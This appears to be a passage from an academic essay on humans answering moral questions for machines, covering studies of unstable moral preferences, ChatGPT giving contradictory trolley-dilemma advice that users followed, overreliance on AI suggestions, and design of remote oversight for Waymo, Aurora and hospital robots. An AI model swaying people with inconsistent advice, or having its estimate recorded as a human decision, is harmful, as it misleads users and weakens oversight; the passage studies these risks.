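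In both studies, researchers could check the decisions against a diagnosis or against what defendants later did. Researchers usually have no such check on whether a nurse was right to put a patient's safety before his privacy, but they can still test whether she would give the same answer again and whether advice changes it.

### The same case on another day

Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In controversial cases, they changed their answers between 10 and 18 per cent of the time on average. Changes were more common when people took longer to answer or found the decision difficult.

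The survey participants were deciding about imaginary patients. A nurse who knew her answer would affect someone might be more careful, but she would also have less time and more distractions. If the figures do apply on a hospital ward, whether a patient gets privacy could sometimes depend on which day the robot asks. Under the system of precedents that Canavotto and Horty propose, an answer the nurse would have reversed a week later could then bind her colleagues.

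A person can change their answer without making a mistake. If Chang is right about hard choices, a person can reasonably choose either of two options that are on a par, and may choose differently next time. But the two patients might still object to being treated differently for no reason anyone could give them. A person who always gives the same answer may also be repeating a mistake.

Asking the same person more than once reduces the effect of this variation. Suppose a nurse departs from her usual answer 15 per cent of the time, independently each time she is asked. If she answers three times and the majority counts, the result differs from her usual answer only about 6 per cent of the time. A robot at the bedside can't wait days for three answers, but a committee that writes norms can meet three times. Its members can also find out whether they disagree with each other, which they couldn't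 learn from one person's repeated answers.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed 767 Americans one of these answers each and asked them to judge a dilemma of this type. Participants tended to agree with the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

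In *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), the same three researchers found that people followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons. This was also true when the advice supposedly came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the danger that people will simply follow the machine's advice is greatest when its own norms don't clearly settle what to do, which is when it most needs their judgement.

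This is a problem for the idea that a robot unsure of the right answer could show the nurse its estimate as a suggestion. She might adopt it and sincerely believe she had reached the decision herself. The hospital's records would then show a human decision, although the machine had largely made it. It would be safer for her to answer first and see the estimate afterwards, with a chance to reconsider if the two differ.

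In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had some participants make their own decision before they saw the machine's, while others had to wait for its recommendation or ask to see it. These measures reduced overreliance on the machine more than explaining the recommendation did. But people liked them less, so a hospital that judged its system by staff satisfaction might remove the features that reduced overreliance.

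### Better conditions for an answer

This evidence is a reason not to assume that an answer is better because a person gave it. It doesn't show that machines would settle moral conflicts better, and ChatGPT's contradictory advice gives no reason to think they would. The evidence also applies mainly to quick answers from one person. People who write or rank norms at design time have the same biases, but they can argue with each other, test a proposed norm on past cases and change it when it fails. The recall shows that they can also get a priority wrong and that someone needs to keep monitoring the results.

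When a machine has to ask while it is running, the designer can improve the answer by giving the person more time. This requires a default that the machine can safely keep up while it waits. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. A stopped car in Austin could also have waited. But Wang points out that some decisions have to be made too quickly to hand over to a person at all.

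The person also needs the right information. Waymo's agents take the next request from a shared pool instead of following one car through its journey, so they haven't seen what led up to each scene. The prompt could make up for some of this by asking separately about the bus and its signals, and by stating that the car will drive on if the answer is "No". For a conflict of obligations, it would also have to show which norms conflict and what each option would sacrifice. Otherwise the person may settle a moral question while believing it is only factual.

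People need the authority to act on the information they have. During the blackout, firefighters could see that a Waymo car was in their way but had to phone the company to get it moved. They couldn't always get through, and the remote operators couldn't always move the car. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds. In a hospital that uses precedents, the nurse at the bedside needs at least a way to suspend a colleague's earlier ruling until someone can review it.

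Finally, people need enough time to think about each question. Waymo assesses its agents on how long they take as well as on whether they are correct, and Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. A speed target may be sensible for checking whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat, but it would be a poor way to assess someone choosing between a patient's privacy and his safety. Systems that ask only when earlier decisions don't settle a case ask fewer questions, but the remaining ones are difficult, so each needs more time. A hospital that set its staffing by the number of questions alone would leave its nurses too little time to answer them.
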